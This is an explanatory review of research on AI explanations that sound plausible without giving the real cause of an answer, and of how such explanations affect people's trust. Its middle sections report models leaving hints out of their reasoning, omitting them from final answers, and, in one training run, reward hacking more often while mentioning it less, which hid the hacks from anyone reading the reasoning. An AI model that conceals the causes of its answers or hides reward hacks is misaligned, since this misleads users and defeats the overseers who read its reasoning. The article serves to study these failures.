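# User trust in AI explanations that sound plausible but did not produce the answer

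## What it means for an explanation to be plausible but not the cause of an answer

An AI system that answers a question can usually also produce an explanation, but the explanation may be clear and convincing without having played any part in producing the answer. Computer scientists measure whether explanations accurately describe the systems that generate them. Psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers study how these explanations affect readers, especially whether they lead people to accept wrong answers.

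For example, someone might ask a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text) a multiple-choice question about which vessel carries oxygen-rich blood from the lungs to the heart. Option A, the pulmonary vein, is correct, and option B is the pulmonary artery. The model answers A. The person then asks again, adding only that a Stanford physiology professor believes the answer is B, and the model answers B. It explains, without mentioning the professor, that B fits because arteries carry oxygen-rich blood and the pulmonary artery connects the lungs and the heart.

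The question and the explanation are only illustrations, but the added line is modeled on one that Young (2026) used in *Lie to Me* to test 12 language models, and such omissions were common in those tests. The added line changed the answer from A to B, since nothing else was different. The rule about arteries cannot have been enough by itself, because the model had the same knowledge of arteries in the first run and answered A. A reader who sees only the second answer gets a neat argument based on a rule that holds for nearly every artery in the body but not for this one.

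### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is true of the system, and faithful if it correctly states what caused the system's output. The argument about arteries is plausible, at least to someone who remembers little physiology, but it is unfaithful. The explanation "the prompt named a professor who believes B" would have been faithful, but it would have convinced almost no one.

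Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and believes that it reflects how the model reached the prediction. They call a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly "the worst-case scenario" in this situation. The judge would have been more cautious if the explanation had been unconvincing.

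Reading an explanation carefully does little to reveal whether it produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could check an explanation against the model's actual workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Ratings by human readers therefore measure plausibility. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which of four earlier sentences a later sentence in a model's reasoning depended on. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

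An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful, so usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that explains its verdict on a text by highlighting parts of it. The system highlights random content words when its verdict is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust verdicts that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights never show what the system based its verdict on.

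Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flaw. The paper adds that developers tune language models to give coherent and helpful replies, and that the models tend to agree with users. Both tendencies make explanations more convincing without making them more accurate about how the model reached its answer.

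### Reasons for an answer and causes of an answer

"Why B?" can mean "why is B right?" or "why did you answer B?" A justification addresses the first question by giving reasons why an answer is right, while a causal account addresses the second. Among people the two often overlap, because someone who holds a belief for good reasons can usually report them, so a listener who asks one question will often accept an answer to the other. In the blood vessels example, the model produced a (bad) justification that readers would naturally take for a causal account.

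*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several uses of explanations: learning, checking whether the explainer has understood, teaching, and assigning blame, as well as justifying and persuading. On this view, plausibility is a goal of the explainer, not a quality of the explanation, and designing AI explanations to be plausible is an ethical issue.

Language models can explain an answer before or after giving it. Reasoning text is the step-by-step text that many current models write before they answer, though users often see only a summary of it. A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer is fixed. People tend to take reasoning text as showing where the answer came from, which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) calls a provenance explanation. But whether an explanation comes before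 or after the answer doesn't show whether it gives the real cause. A model can leave the professor out of its reasoning text, and a post-hoc explanation can name the professor correctly.

An explanation can fail to give the cause of an answer in several ways, some of which mislead people more than others. It may be empty, with the form of a reason but no information, such as "the answer is B because B is the option that best fits the question." Psychologists call this a placebic explanation. It may be true but irrelevant, like the remark that the human heart has four chambers. Or it may be false, like the claim about the pulmonary artery. A model can also write something false about itself, such as that it consulted a textbook when it did not.

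In the remaining case, the explanation is correct but did not cause the answer. Suppose the model first answered B, then switched to A when the added line named the pulmonary vein, and explained correctly that the pulmonary veins bring blood back from the lungs after it has taken up oxygen. A physiology teacher would give the explanation full marks, but the model would still have changed its answer because of the professor. Young summarises a study in which something similar happened. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 445 logic puzzles, with hints in some of the prompts. The model's reasoning text acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

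### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure with ratings. Reliance is whether the person adopts the system's answer. Someone may rate a system as untrustworthy and still rely on its answer because checking it would take too much time and effort.

Over-reliance means adopting a wrong answer. Appropriate reliance means adopting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and most of the designs researchers have tried aim to produce it. Terms vary between papers. Palod and colleagues write of "appropriate trust" where others would write of reliance, and they define "false trust" as the share of incorrect answers among those a person judged correct. They note that a user who rejected every answer would do best on this measure but get no use out of the system.

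Two quantities from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions under uncertainty, help with this. Let H be the share of right answers that a person accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. Then:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F). It measures how well the person tells right answers from wrong ones.
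- Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]. It measures general readiness to accept, and a lower value means accepting more of everything.

Suppose a person accepts 70% of a system's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The designers add explanations, and the person now accepts 85% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Sensitivity has hardly moved, from 1.05 to 1.04. The criterion has dropped from 0 to −0.52. Anyone who looked only at the right answers would report a success, but the person has become readier to say yes and no better at knowing when to. (The figures are made up.)

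When answers are numbers rather than choices, many experimenters instead use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). If a person guesses 40, sees the system's estimate of 60 and settles on 55, they have moved 15 of a possible 20, so the weight is 0.75.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Nobody can read the cause of an answer off the model directly, so researchers change something that they suspect of being a cause and watch what happens. Young's procedure is typical:

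1. Put the question to the model without any hint and record the answer.
2. Put it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Count the hint as a cause only if the answer changes and the new answer is the one hinted at.
4. In those cases, look in the explanation for the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases from step 3 in which the explanation acknowledges the hint. It excludes cases where the professor's hint had no effect, because a faithful explanation of those answers would not need to mention it.

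Young used six kinds of hint. Besides the professor, these included a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, a tag that looked like part of an answer key, a note about what the automatic grader expected, and a statement that someone had got the answer by breaking into the answer database. The sixth kind added no text and only moved the target option to position A.

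The logic is broadly sound, but each step has a weakness. An answer may change for reasons unrelated to the hint. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs, and that even removing a comma can change the answer. Young reduced this problem by turning off the random element in the models' output, and step 3 screens out some accidental changes, but not all. With four options, an answer that switches at random will land on the hinted one about a third of the time.

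It is hard to decide whether an explanation acknowledges a hint. Young tried two methods. The first searched for words such as "professor" and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The second asked a single language model, in every case, whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. On the same 10,276 cases, the first method gave an overall faithfulness rate of 82.6% and the second 69.7%. For the professor hint, the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. Most of the reasoning texts mentioned the professor, but in about half of them the second method found no sign that the answer depended on the professor's view. For example, the first method would count "the professor favours B, but let me work it out" as acknowledging the hint, while the second would not.

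Mentioning the hint does not prove that an explanation is faithful, because the explanation may still misdescribe everything else that went into the answer. One clear omission, however, is enough to show that it is unfaithful in that respect. Jacovi and Goldberg predicted in 2020 that this asymmetry would produce an endless run of negative results, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input on which it goes wrong. They proposed that researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. The field still has no agreed scale for this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes competing proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so conclusions vary with the task and the model.

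### What the tests have found

The hint test goes back to 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues. As Young summarises it, they planted biasing features in prompts, for instance by arranging worked examples so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern, or by attributing a suggested answer to an authority. These features shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models did not mention them in their step-by-step explanations. Those models wrote out their steps because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models to produce long reasoning text by default, and one could hope that text which helps a model reach its answer would also be more faithful.

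In 2025, a team led by Yanda Chen at the AI company Anthropic tested that hope on two such models. By Young's account, the reasoning text mentioned the hints that had influenced the answer in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful reasoning texts were longer than the faithful ones, so length and apparent thoroughness were not signs of faithfulness. Training that rewarded right answers made the reasoning texts slightly more faithful at first, then stopped helping. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning text mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

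Young's measurements, from March 2026, cover 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. The rates range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Most of the apparent improvement over Anthropic's 25% and 39% is probably an artefact. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference between its two scores to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. Comparisons within Young's study are safer. The newer DeepSeek model scored 15 points higher than the older one, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than its predecessor, QwQ-32B. Both pairs suggest improvement, but two pairs are thin evidence of a trend. Model size was almost no use in predicting the rates.

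How often the models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its kind. Judged by the stricter method, they acknowledged the break-in at the answer database 79.4% of the time and the grader's expectations 77.7% of the time, but the professor's opinion only 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. Young suggests that training may encourage models to flag anything that looks like cheating, while deference to an authority conflicts with training for independent reasoning. The pattern is unfortunate for ordinary users, because few of them paste stolen answer keys into a chatbot, but many tell it their own opinion or that of somebody they respect.

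These percentages describe the reasoning text, and users who read only the final answer see even less. In a separate keyword count, Young found hints mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong, because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. A keyword count cannot distinguish concealment from brevity, but in either case a person who reads only the final answer does not learn about the hint.

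Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a run where training put pressure directly on a model's written reasoning (passage reproduced in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The model sometimes used "reward hacks", tricks that earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

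Anyone following the run by reading the model's reasoning would have thought the model was improving. This was one small run and not part of any production model, but Google could compare it with a similar run that put no pressure on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the pressure probably caused the apparent improvement. Once training rewards text for how it looks, the text's appearance is no longer a good guide to the model's behaviour.

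### Evidence that self-explanations predict behaviour

The hint test looks for failures, so it tends to find them. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that such tests do not measure how much correct information explanations carry, and that the tests will stop being informative once planted hints no longer mislead models. They start instead from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next.

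They gave a model a case from a real dataset, for instance a description of a patient, and had it answer a yes-or-no question (does this patient have heart disease?) and explain the answer. They then picked a second real case that differed from the first in at most two features. Another AI model, the predictor, guessed how the first model would answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

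gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions less accurate.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues also had other models write explanations for answers on which they agreed with the first model. Those explanations helped less, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so a self-explanation is unlikely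 to reflect real introspection. The second finding is more telling than the first because, if lack of access were the whole truth, a capable outside model that gave the same answer should be able to write an equally useful explanation. The finding does not show how a model gains knowledge of itself, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that self-explanations are only plausible stories.

A gain of 37% still leaves most of the predictor's errors in place. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong guess. One came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. Its answer was to continue, and its explanation was that with equal numbers on each side it would follow the principle of not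 taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, its answer was to swerve and kill the four men.

Such striking cases were not typical. In a task about predicting people's income, explanations were misleading most often when education or occupation was changed, while changing sex, race or age made no difference to the rate. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly have trouble putting complicated criteria into words and are seldom hiding a bias. Two features of the design limit how far the positive results generalize. The predictors were AI models, which may extract more or less from an explanation than a person would. The questions were also yes-or-no judgements about tidy records, which are very different from most of what people ask an AI assistant.

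The two lines of work conflict less than their titles suggest. A hint test checks whether an explanation leaves out one particular cause, usually one the developers would prefer the model to ignore. The prediction test measures whether an explanation helps predict the model's answers in similar ordinary cases. A model that accurately describes its usual criteria could do well on the prediction test but fail the hint test whenever something unusual in the prompt overrode those criteria.

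### When a user needs the cause

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know what caused it. A defendant who is told that a risk score rests on three earlier arrests can dispute the arrests, but winning that dispute won't change the score if it was actually based on his postcode. Anyone looking for bias also needs to know the cause. GPT-5.2's first explanation appealed to a respectable principle, not taking active measures, so no reader could have faulted the model based on that explanation alone. The bias appeared only when the researchers ran the second case, and users of an assistant rarely think to run one.

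Predicting the model's next answer also requires knowing what caused this one. A student who believes the explanation about arteries will expect the model to apply the same rule to the next question, but its answer may depend on whose opinion is in the prompt.

For many other purposes, a sound justification is enough. A reader who can follow each step of a model's proof doesn't need to know how the model found it. The same is mostly true of code that passes its tests, or a claim with a reference the reader can look up. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations the same way, as arguments for a person to weigh, though they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That warning holds for someone who wants to contest the decision or audit the system. It applies much less when a medical system sets out the evidence for and against each candidate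 diagnosis and leaves the decision to the doctor, because a doctor who checks whether the evidence fits the patient is acting on the evidence, wherever the argument came from.

All of this holds only if the reader can tell a sound justification from one that merely seems right, and is willing to do the checking this takes. A reader who remembers that the pulmonary artery is an exception will reject answer B whatever the model writes, but that reader had little reason to ask.

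## Explanations that contain no information

Readers can most easily check whether an explanation contains any information. A placebic explanation, such as "we recommend this route because it is the best one for you", contains none. If a system can attach the same sentence to right and wrong answers, the sentence can't help anyone tell them apart. It could still lower people's threshold for accepting an answer, so that they accept more of both. Whether people respond this way depends on their habits, and psychologists first looked for the relevant habit in an experiment at a photocopier.

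### The photocopier experiment

Most requests that come with a reason are reasonable, so people who have heard many of them may stop paying attention to the reason. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, described this as following a script in which people comply when a request for a favour comes with a reason. They tested the idea on 120 adults who came to use the copier at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York.

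An experimenter sat at a library table within sight of the machine. When someone had put their material on the copier and was about to pay, the experimenter walked over and asked to go first, using one of three wordings:

- Request only: "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?"
- Placebic reason: the same request, plus "because I have to make copies"
- Real reason: the same request, plus "because I'm in a rush"

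The experimenter sometimes had 20 pages instead of 5. The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and large if fewer.

If people attend to the content of a reason, the placebic wording should do no better than the bare request, since anyone who wants a copier obviously has copies to make. If they respond to the form, it should do as well as the real reason and better than the bare request. These are the shares of people who let the experimenter go first:

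| Wording | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Placebic reason | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real reason | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

When the favour was small, people behaved as if the word "because" were enough, but the placebic reason made no difference when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow the script when complying takes little effort and start to think when it takes more. However, the real reason's advantage for large favours was not statistically significant, so the evidence that people had begun to weigh reasons is weaker than the table suggests.

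Langer and colleagues looked for the same habit in office mail. They collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that most were unsigned requests. Then they sent 40 secretaries a memo whose only instruction was to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten who got an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 60% of those who got a less familiar form, such as a signed demand. That difference is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. The 60% rate also fits the theory poorly, because it suggests that secretaries mostly comply with harmless memos, whatever their form.

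### Replications and criticisms

The famous result rests on a difference of five people. For small favours, 14 of 15 people complied when given the placebic reason, compared with 9 of 15 who heard the bare request. One of the two experimenters, who ran half of the sessions, knew the hypotheses. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) put the difference at 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. That is just over two standard errors, in a study that offered many possible comparisons. With small and large favours pooled, compliance was 37.5% for the bare request, 50% for the placebic reason and 62.5% for the real one. This reduces the placebic advantage to 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11.

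The evidence that the effect depends on the size of the favour is no stronger. Gelman estimated the difference in effect between small and large favours at 33 points, with a standard error of 19. He concluded that the data are too noisy to show the effect, not that it doesn't exist.

Gelman searched for replications and found a partial one in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985). Folkes also sent experimenters to people at copying machines, but varied the reason they gave. In a study of 82 people, fewer complied with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick". Both have the form of a reason, so people who responded only to the form would have complied equally often with each. Two further studies, of 42 and 96 people, included the original requests, and neither reproduced the original result. Folkes took these results as evidence that people do process what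 they hear.

Langer and her co-authors replied in the same journal that "people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." This is consistent with the 1978 table but claims much less than most readers have concluded from it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, for instance, wrote that "almost any statement that had the general form of an explanation was accepted", although three-quarters of the people who heard the placebic reason for a large favour refused. The linguist Mark Liberman, whom Gelman quotes, objected that Kahneman had turned a difference between groups into a rule about how everybody behaves.

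Compliance with an empty reason is also doubtful evidence of mindlessness. Langer and colleagues conceded that their participants may have been thinking about something other than what the experimenters had in mind. A stranger who adds "because I have to make copies" may seem more polite, and letting a polite person go first to copy five pages is hardly mindless.

### A nutrition app with placebic explanations

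Four decades later, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues applied the photocopier study's design to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty Germans with IT backgrounds used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended salad and offered two alternatives.

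Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic explanations, in which the system requested personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm" and favoured the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The other ten saw fuller explanations that mentioned calorie needs, body mass index and how certain the system was.

Only 2 of the 10 people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 in the placebic group and all 10 in the group given fuller explanations. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, and all 10 said this was because the mother disliked it. Four people in each of the other groups chose it. Three people in the placebic group said the app had not told them enough to justify overriding the mother's preferences.

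A study with ten people per group can detect a very large difference, but it can't establish that two groups are equal. The gap in stated trust between 2 of 10 and 9 of 10 is hard to attribute to chance. A gap as wide as 0 against 4 salads, however, would appear about 9% of the time even if the explanations had no effect. The two groups that each chose 4 salads could have true rates that differ by more than 30 percentage points in either direction. Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues only described their results, and wrote that placebic explanations "may" invoke similar trust. Trust may have differed somewhat, since 6 people in the fuller group strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with 3 in the placebic group.

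The placebic text also contained some information. It told users that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", and those in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. They may have responded to this promise rather than to wording that only looked like a reason. The app was also a mock-up with no working algorithm, so even the "real" explanations were unfaithful, and the experiment in effect compared a less detailed plausible explanation with a more detailed one.

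The most useful contribution of the study by Eiband and colleagues is its suggestion that researchers compare a new kind of explanation with a placebic one as well as with none. Without the placebic comparison, researchers cannot tell whether users responded to the explanation's content or merely to its presence.

### Satisfaction without understanding

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) made that comparison with 189 people, testing what they had learned as well as asking what they thought. Participants chose when somebody should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Waiting raises the monthly payment but leaves fewer years to collect it.

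Participants practised on ten made-up individuals and couples, then took a test on ten more without help, with a bonus for accuracy. During practice, everyone saw the best filing age after each attempt. One group of 63 saw nothing else. The other two groups, also of 63 each, saw an explanation from an "AI agent" as well, which was placebic for one group and informative for the other. For a single person who should wait, the placebic explanation only restated the answer: "filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The informative one was that the person's long lifespan made it worth filing later for higher payments, a rule that a learner can apply to the next case.

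On the test, people who had seen informative explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average. The figure was 2.87 years for those who had seen no explanations and 3.05 for those who had seen placebic ones. The comparisons came out as follows:

- Informative against placebic: significantly better on both error (p = .0025) and bonus (p = .0075).
- Informative against none: significantly better on bonus (p = .0362) but not on error (p = .0733).
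- Placebic against none: no significant difference on either measure, and statistically equivalent within the margins the researchers had chosen.

Error and bonus can give different results because the bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so a miss of seven years reduced it no more than a miss of four. The evidence that informative explanations beat placebic ones is solid, but whether they beat no explanation depends on which measure is used. The placebic group happened to do slightly worse than the group with no explanations, which made it easier to beat.

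People's ratings of the agent did not reflect any of this. Satisfaction with the agent, rated on a 7-point scale, was equivalent in the placebic and informative groups to within half a point, though this equivalence was barely significant (p = .048). The paper's title gives this result more weight than it deserves. Two of the three statements behind the score were about whether people had enjoyed the agent or the collaboration, and people can enjoy using an agent without believing that it taught them anything. Only one statement was about the agent's explanations.

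The results for other ratings were less clear. Shymanski and colleagues asked whether the explanations had given insight or made the scenarios easier to understand, and how satisfied participants were with the practice section. The two groups did not differ significantly on either measure, but the researchers could not show that they were equivalent. People who made smaller errors on the test gave higher ratings on both measures, which is not surprising, since participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test, before they filled in the survey. Satisfaction with the agent was not significantly related to performance.

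Researchers often confuse the claim that placebic explanations satisfy people as much as informative ones with the claim that they satisfy people more than no explanation. Ratings of the agent support the first claim. The photocopier experiment would suggest the second, and Shymanski and colleagues predicted it, but they found no significant difference in satisfaction with the practice section between the placebic group and the group without explanations (p = .61).

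### Explanations that failed to raise trust

Several experiments suggest the opposite, although most used random or invented explanations, not strictly placebic ones. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then label them again while seeing a classifier's verdicts. The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw four highlighted words in each tweet that had driven the verdict, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlighting.

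Across 286 usable responses, highlighting never raised stated trust, and the classifier's accuracy affected trust more than any explanation did. For the classifier with 76% accuracy, random highlights lowered the average rating from 2.6 to 2.2, while faithful ones left it unchanged. For the classifier with 97% accuracy, both kinds of highlights lowered it from 3.0 to 2.7.

Papenmeier and colleagues also counted how often participants abandoned a correct label for the classifier's wrong one. With the 97% accurate classifier, this happened in 36% of possible cases when people saw faithful highlights, 17% when they saw random ones and 6% when they saw none. The people who saw no highlights had stated the most trust but were misled least often. However, a classifier this accurate makes only about one mistake in 15 tweets, so there were very few cases to count. The pattern did not recur with the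 76% accurate classifier, where all three rates were between 11% and 13%. Papenmeier and colleagues describe the measure as ambiguous and highly variable.

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues had 60 students review 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier, which was right either 95% or 70% of the time. Boxes on the pictures marked distinguishing features, such as ears and snouts, for some students, and background or nondescript patches of fur for others. The students then predicted whether the classifier would get each of 50 new images right.

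People who had seen the senseless boxes expected significantly more mistakes than those who had seen sensible boxes or none, although everyone could see which labels had been correct. Reassuringly, people who had seen sensible boxes did not expect higher accuracy than those who had seen none. But Nourani and colleagues point out that a classifier might really rely on a patch of grass. A box around the grass would then be a faithful explanation, and users would rate the system lower because of it. Whether that lower rating is justified depends on whether future pictures will also contain the grass.

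In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 people listened to clips of old Eurovision Song Contest entries, read the lyrics and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They could change their guesses after seeing predictions from ABBA-cadabra, a fictional AI system whose predictions the researchers made right half the time. Half of the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. These explanations were fluent and detailed but contained no information about how the predictions were made.

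The median trust score, on a scale from −2 to 2, was −0.22 for people who saw explanations and −0.55 for those who did not. Of the 40 people with explanations, 7 ever switched to the system's answer, compared with 10 of the 40 without. These results are poor evidence that explanations make people say they trust a system more while following it less. Only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, and Spillner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in switching. The group with explanations had, by chance, guessed better before seeing any predictions (70% correct against 63%), so its members had less reason to switch.

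The apparent source of an explanation may also matter. In *In AI We Trust?*, Liu (2021) had 491 people use a website that was supposedly an AI system for detecting fake news or assessing personality. Some were told that it followed rules written by people, others that it had learned its rules from data. According to Shymanski and colleagues, placebic explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. The "human" source in Liu's experiment was still a computer system, but one whose rules were written by people.

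Shymanski and colleagues summarise a similar result from Lee and co-authors, in which placebic explanations made human moderators of online comments seem less biased, but not AI moderators. This would make sense if people learned the script from dealing with other people, since even a useless reason from a person is a sign of courtesy. But that can't fully explain the effect, because the nutrition app attributed its placebic reasons to an algorithm and stated trust was still much higher with them than without. Shymanski and colleagues also cite Pias and co-authors, who found that placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier.

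### Why the results differ

Langer and colleagues would explain the difference by the stakes. People accept a placebic reason when agreeing matters little to them, and planning lunch for an imaginary mother has almost no consequences. The Eurovision participants had already committed to a guess and were competing on a leader-board, so following the system meant giving up their own view. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments also differ in many other ways. None of these AI experiments varied only the stakes, and the photocopier study has too little data on large favours to settle the matter. Eiband and colleagues suggested a test with high-risk decisions, such as medical ones.

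The choice of measure explains more. Ratings and behaviour did not match in the tweet experiment, and perhaps in the Eurovision one, though the mismatches ran in opposite directions. The groups choosing filing ages liked the agent equally but learned different amounts. Questionnaire findings that users "trust" a placebic explanation are therefore a poor guide to whether they will act on the answer. The photocopier, salad and pension experiments measured behaviour, but none measured over-reliance. Nobody at the photocopier could give a wrong answer, the salad was a matter of taste, and the people in the pension test had no advice to follow. Whether placebic explanations make people more willing to accept wrong answers is still a conjecture.

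The best-supported difference is whether readers can see that something is missing. Anyone can tell that a box around a patch of lawn doesn't show how to recognise a dog, and the students had to rate every explanation, so they were unlikely to overlook the problem. A sentence such as "filing at 70 produces the most benefits" is harder to fault, because a person who knows little about pensions doesn't know what a better explanation would contain. In the tweet experiment, even faithful highlights lowered trust in the most accurate classifier, perhaps because the words a statistical model relies on look odd to people. Trust depends on whether the explanation is plausible to the reader, and readers' knowledge limits how much missing information they can detect.

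People can fail to notice that a detailed explanation contains no information, even when they have been told enough to realize it. The Eurovision participants had been told that the system learned only from artists' names, countries and lyrics. Some of its explanations included praise for a singer's emotive delivery or a song's upbeat tempo, but nobody remarked that the system had no way of hearing either.

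## Explanations that are irrelevant, false or hide the real cause

Researchers can only infer what caused a language model's answer. With a simpler system, they can write the decision rule themselves, so they know what a faithful explanation would contain and can test whether people notice when that content is missing.

### A bar-exam predictor that used only race and gender

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, wrote a very simple rule and presented it as an "AI system" that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice in the US. Using only race and gender, it predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass.

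In a dataset of 20,000 people who took the exam between 1991 and 1997, the rule was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

Eighty-three people, recruited online, each looked at eight candidates and the system's predictions, and judged whether each candidate would pass. Everything they saw about the system was true, but the amount varied:

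- Baseline (28 people): the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system.
- Accuracy (27 people): the same, plus statistics on the system's accuracy.
- Everything (28 people): all of the above, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

None of the extra detail showed how the system made its predictions. The charts covered every attribute in the data, which implied that the system used them all. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results, not what the system would have predicted for them. The system would have failed every Black man in the data. Only a fraction of them had actually failed, so showing the real results helped to hide this.

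People who saw everything agreed with the system 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Following the system accounted for 89.3% of their mistakes, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. The second comparison is less informative than it looks, because anyone who follows a system more often will make more mistakes by accepting its wrong predictions and fewer by rejecting its right ones. Correll and colleagues report accuracy only for all participants together (66.6%), so it is unclear whether the extra detail made people's judgements worse or just more like the system's.

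Trust was also higher among people who saw everything, whose total on the trust questionnaire averaged 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the baseline group. The accuracy group averaged 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either. People who saw everything were also more satisfied with the explanation than the other groups (34.2 against 26.4).

The evidence that the details made the system seem fairer is weaker. Participants answered four questions about fairness on a 7-point scale. Only the ratings on race differed significantly (p = .035), with an average of 3.9 in the baseline group and 4.8 in the other two groups. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and overall ethics did not. The race result would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, which for four questions requires a p-value below .0125. However, the averages for all four questions differed in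 the same direction.

In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group raised a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully identified the rule, though three people, one in each group, identified part of it, for instance by naming race along with family income. A law student made the thoughtful criticism that test scores, grades and class rank can't capture a whole person, but the system used none of the three.

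The experiment had no group that saw the real rule, so it can't show how much of people's approval depended on not knowing the rule. An earlier study included such a group.

### A bail predictor with race left out of the explanation

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant can go free until trial. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a prediction system should use and which it should leave out. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

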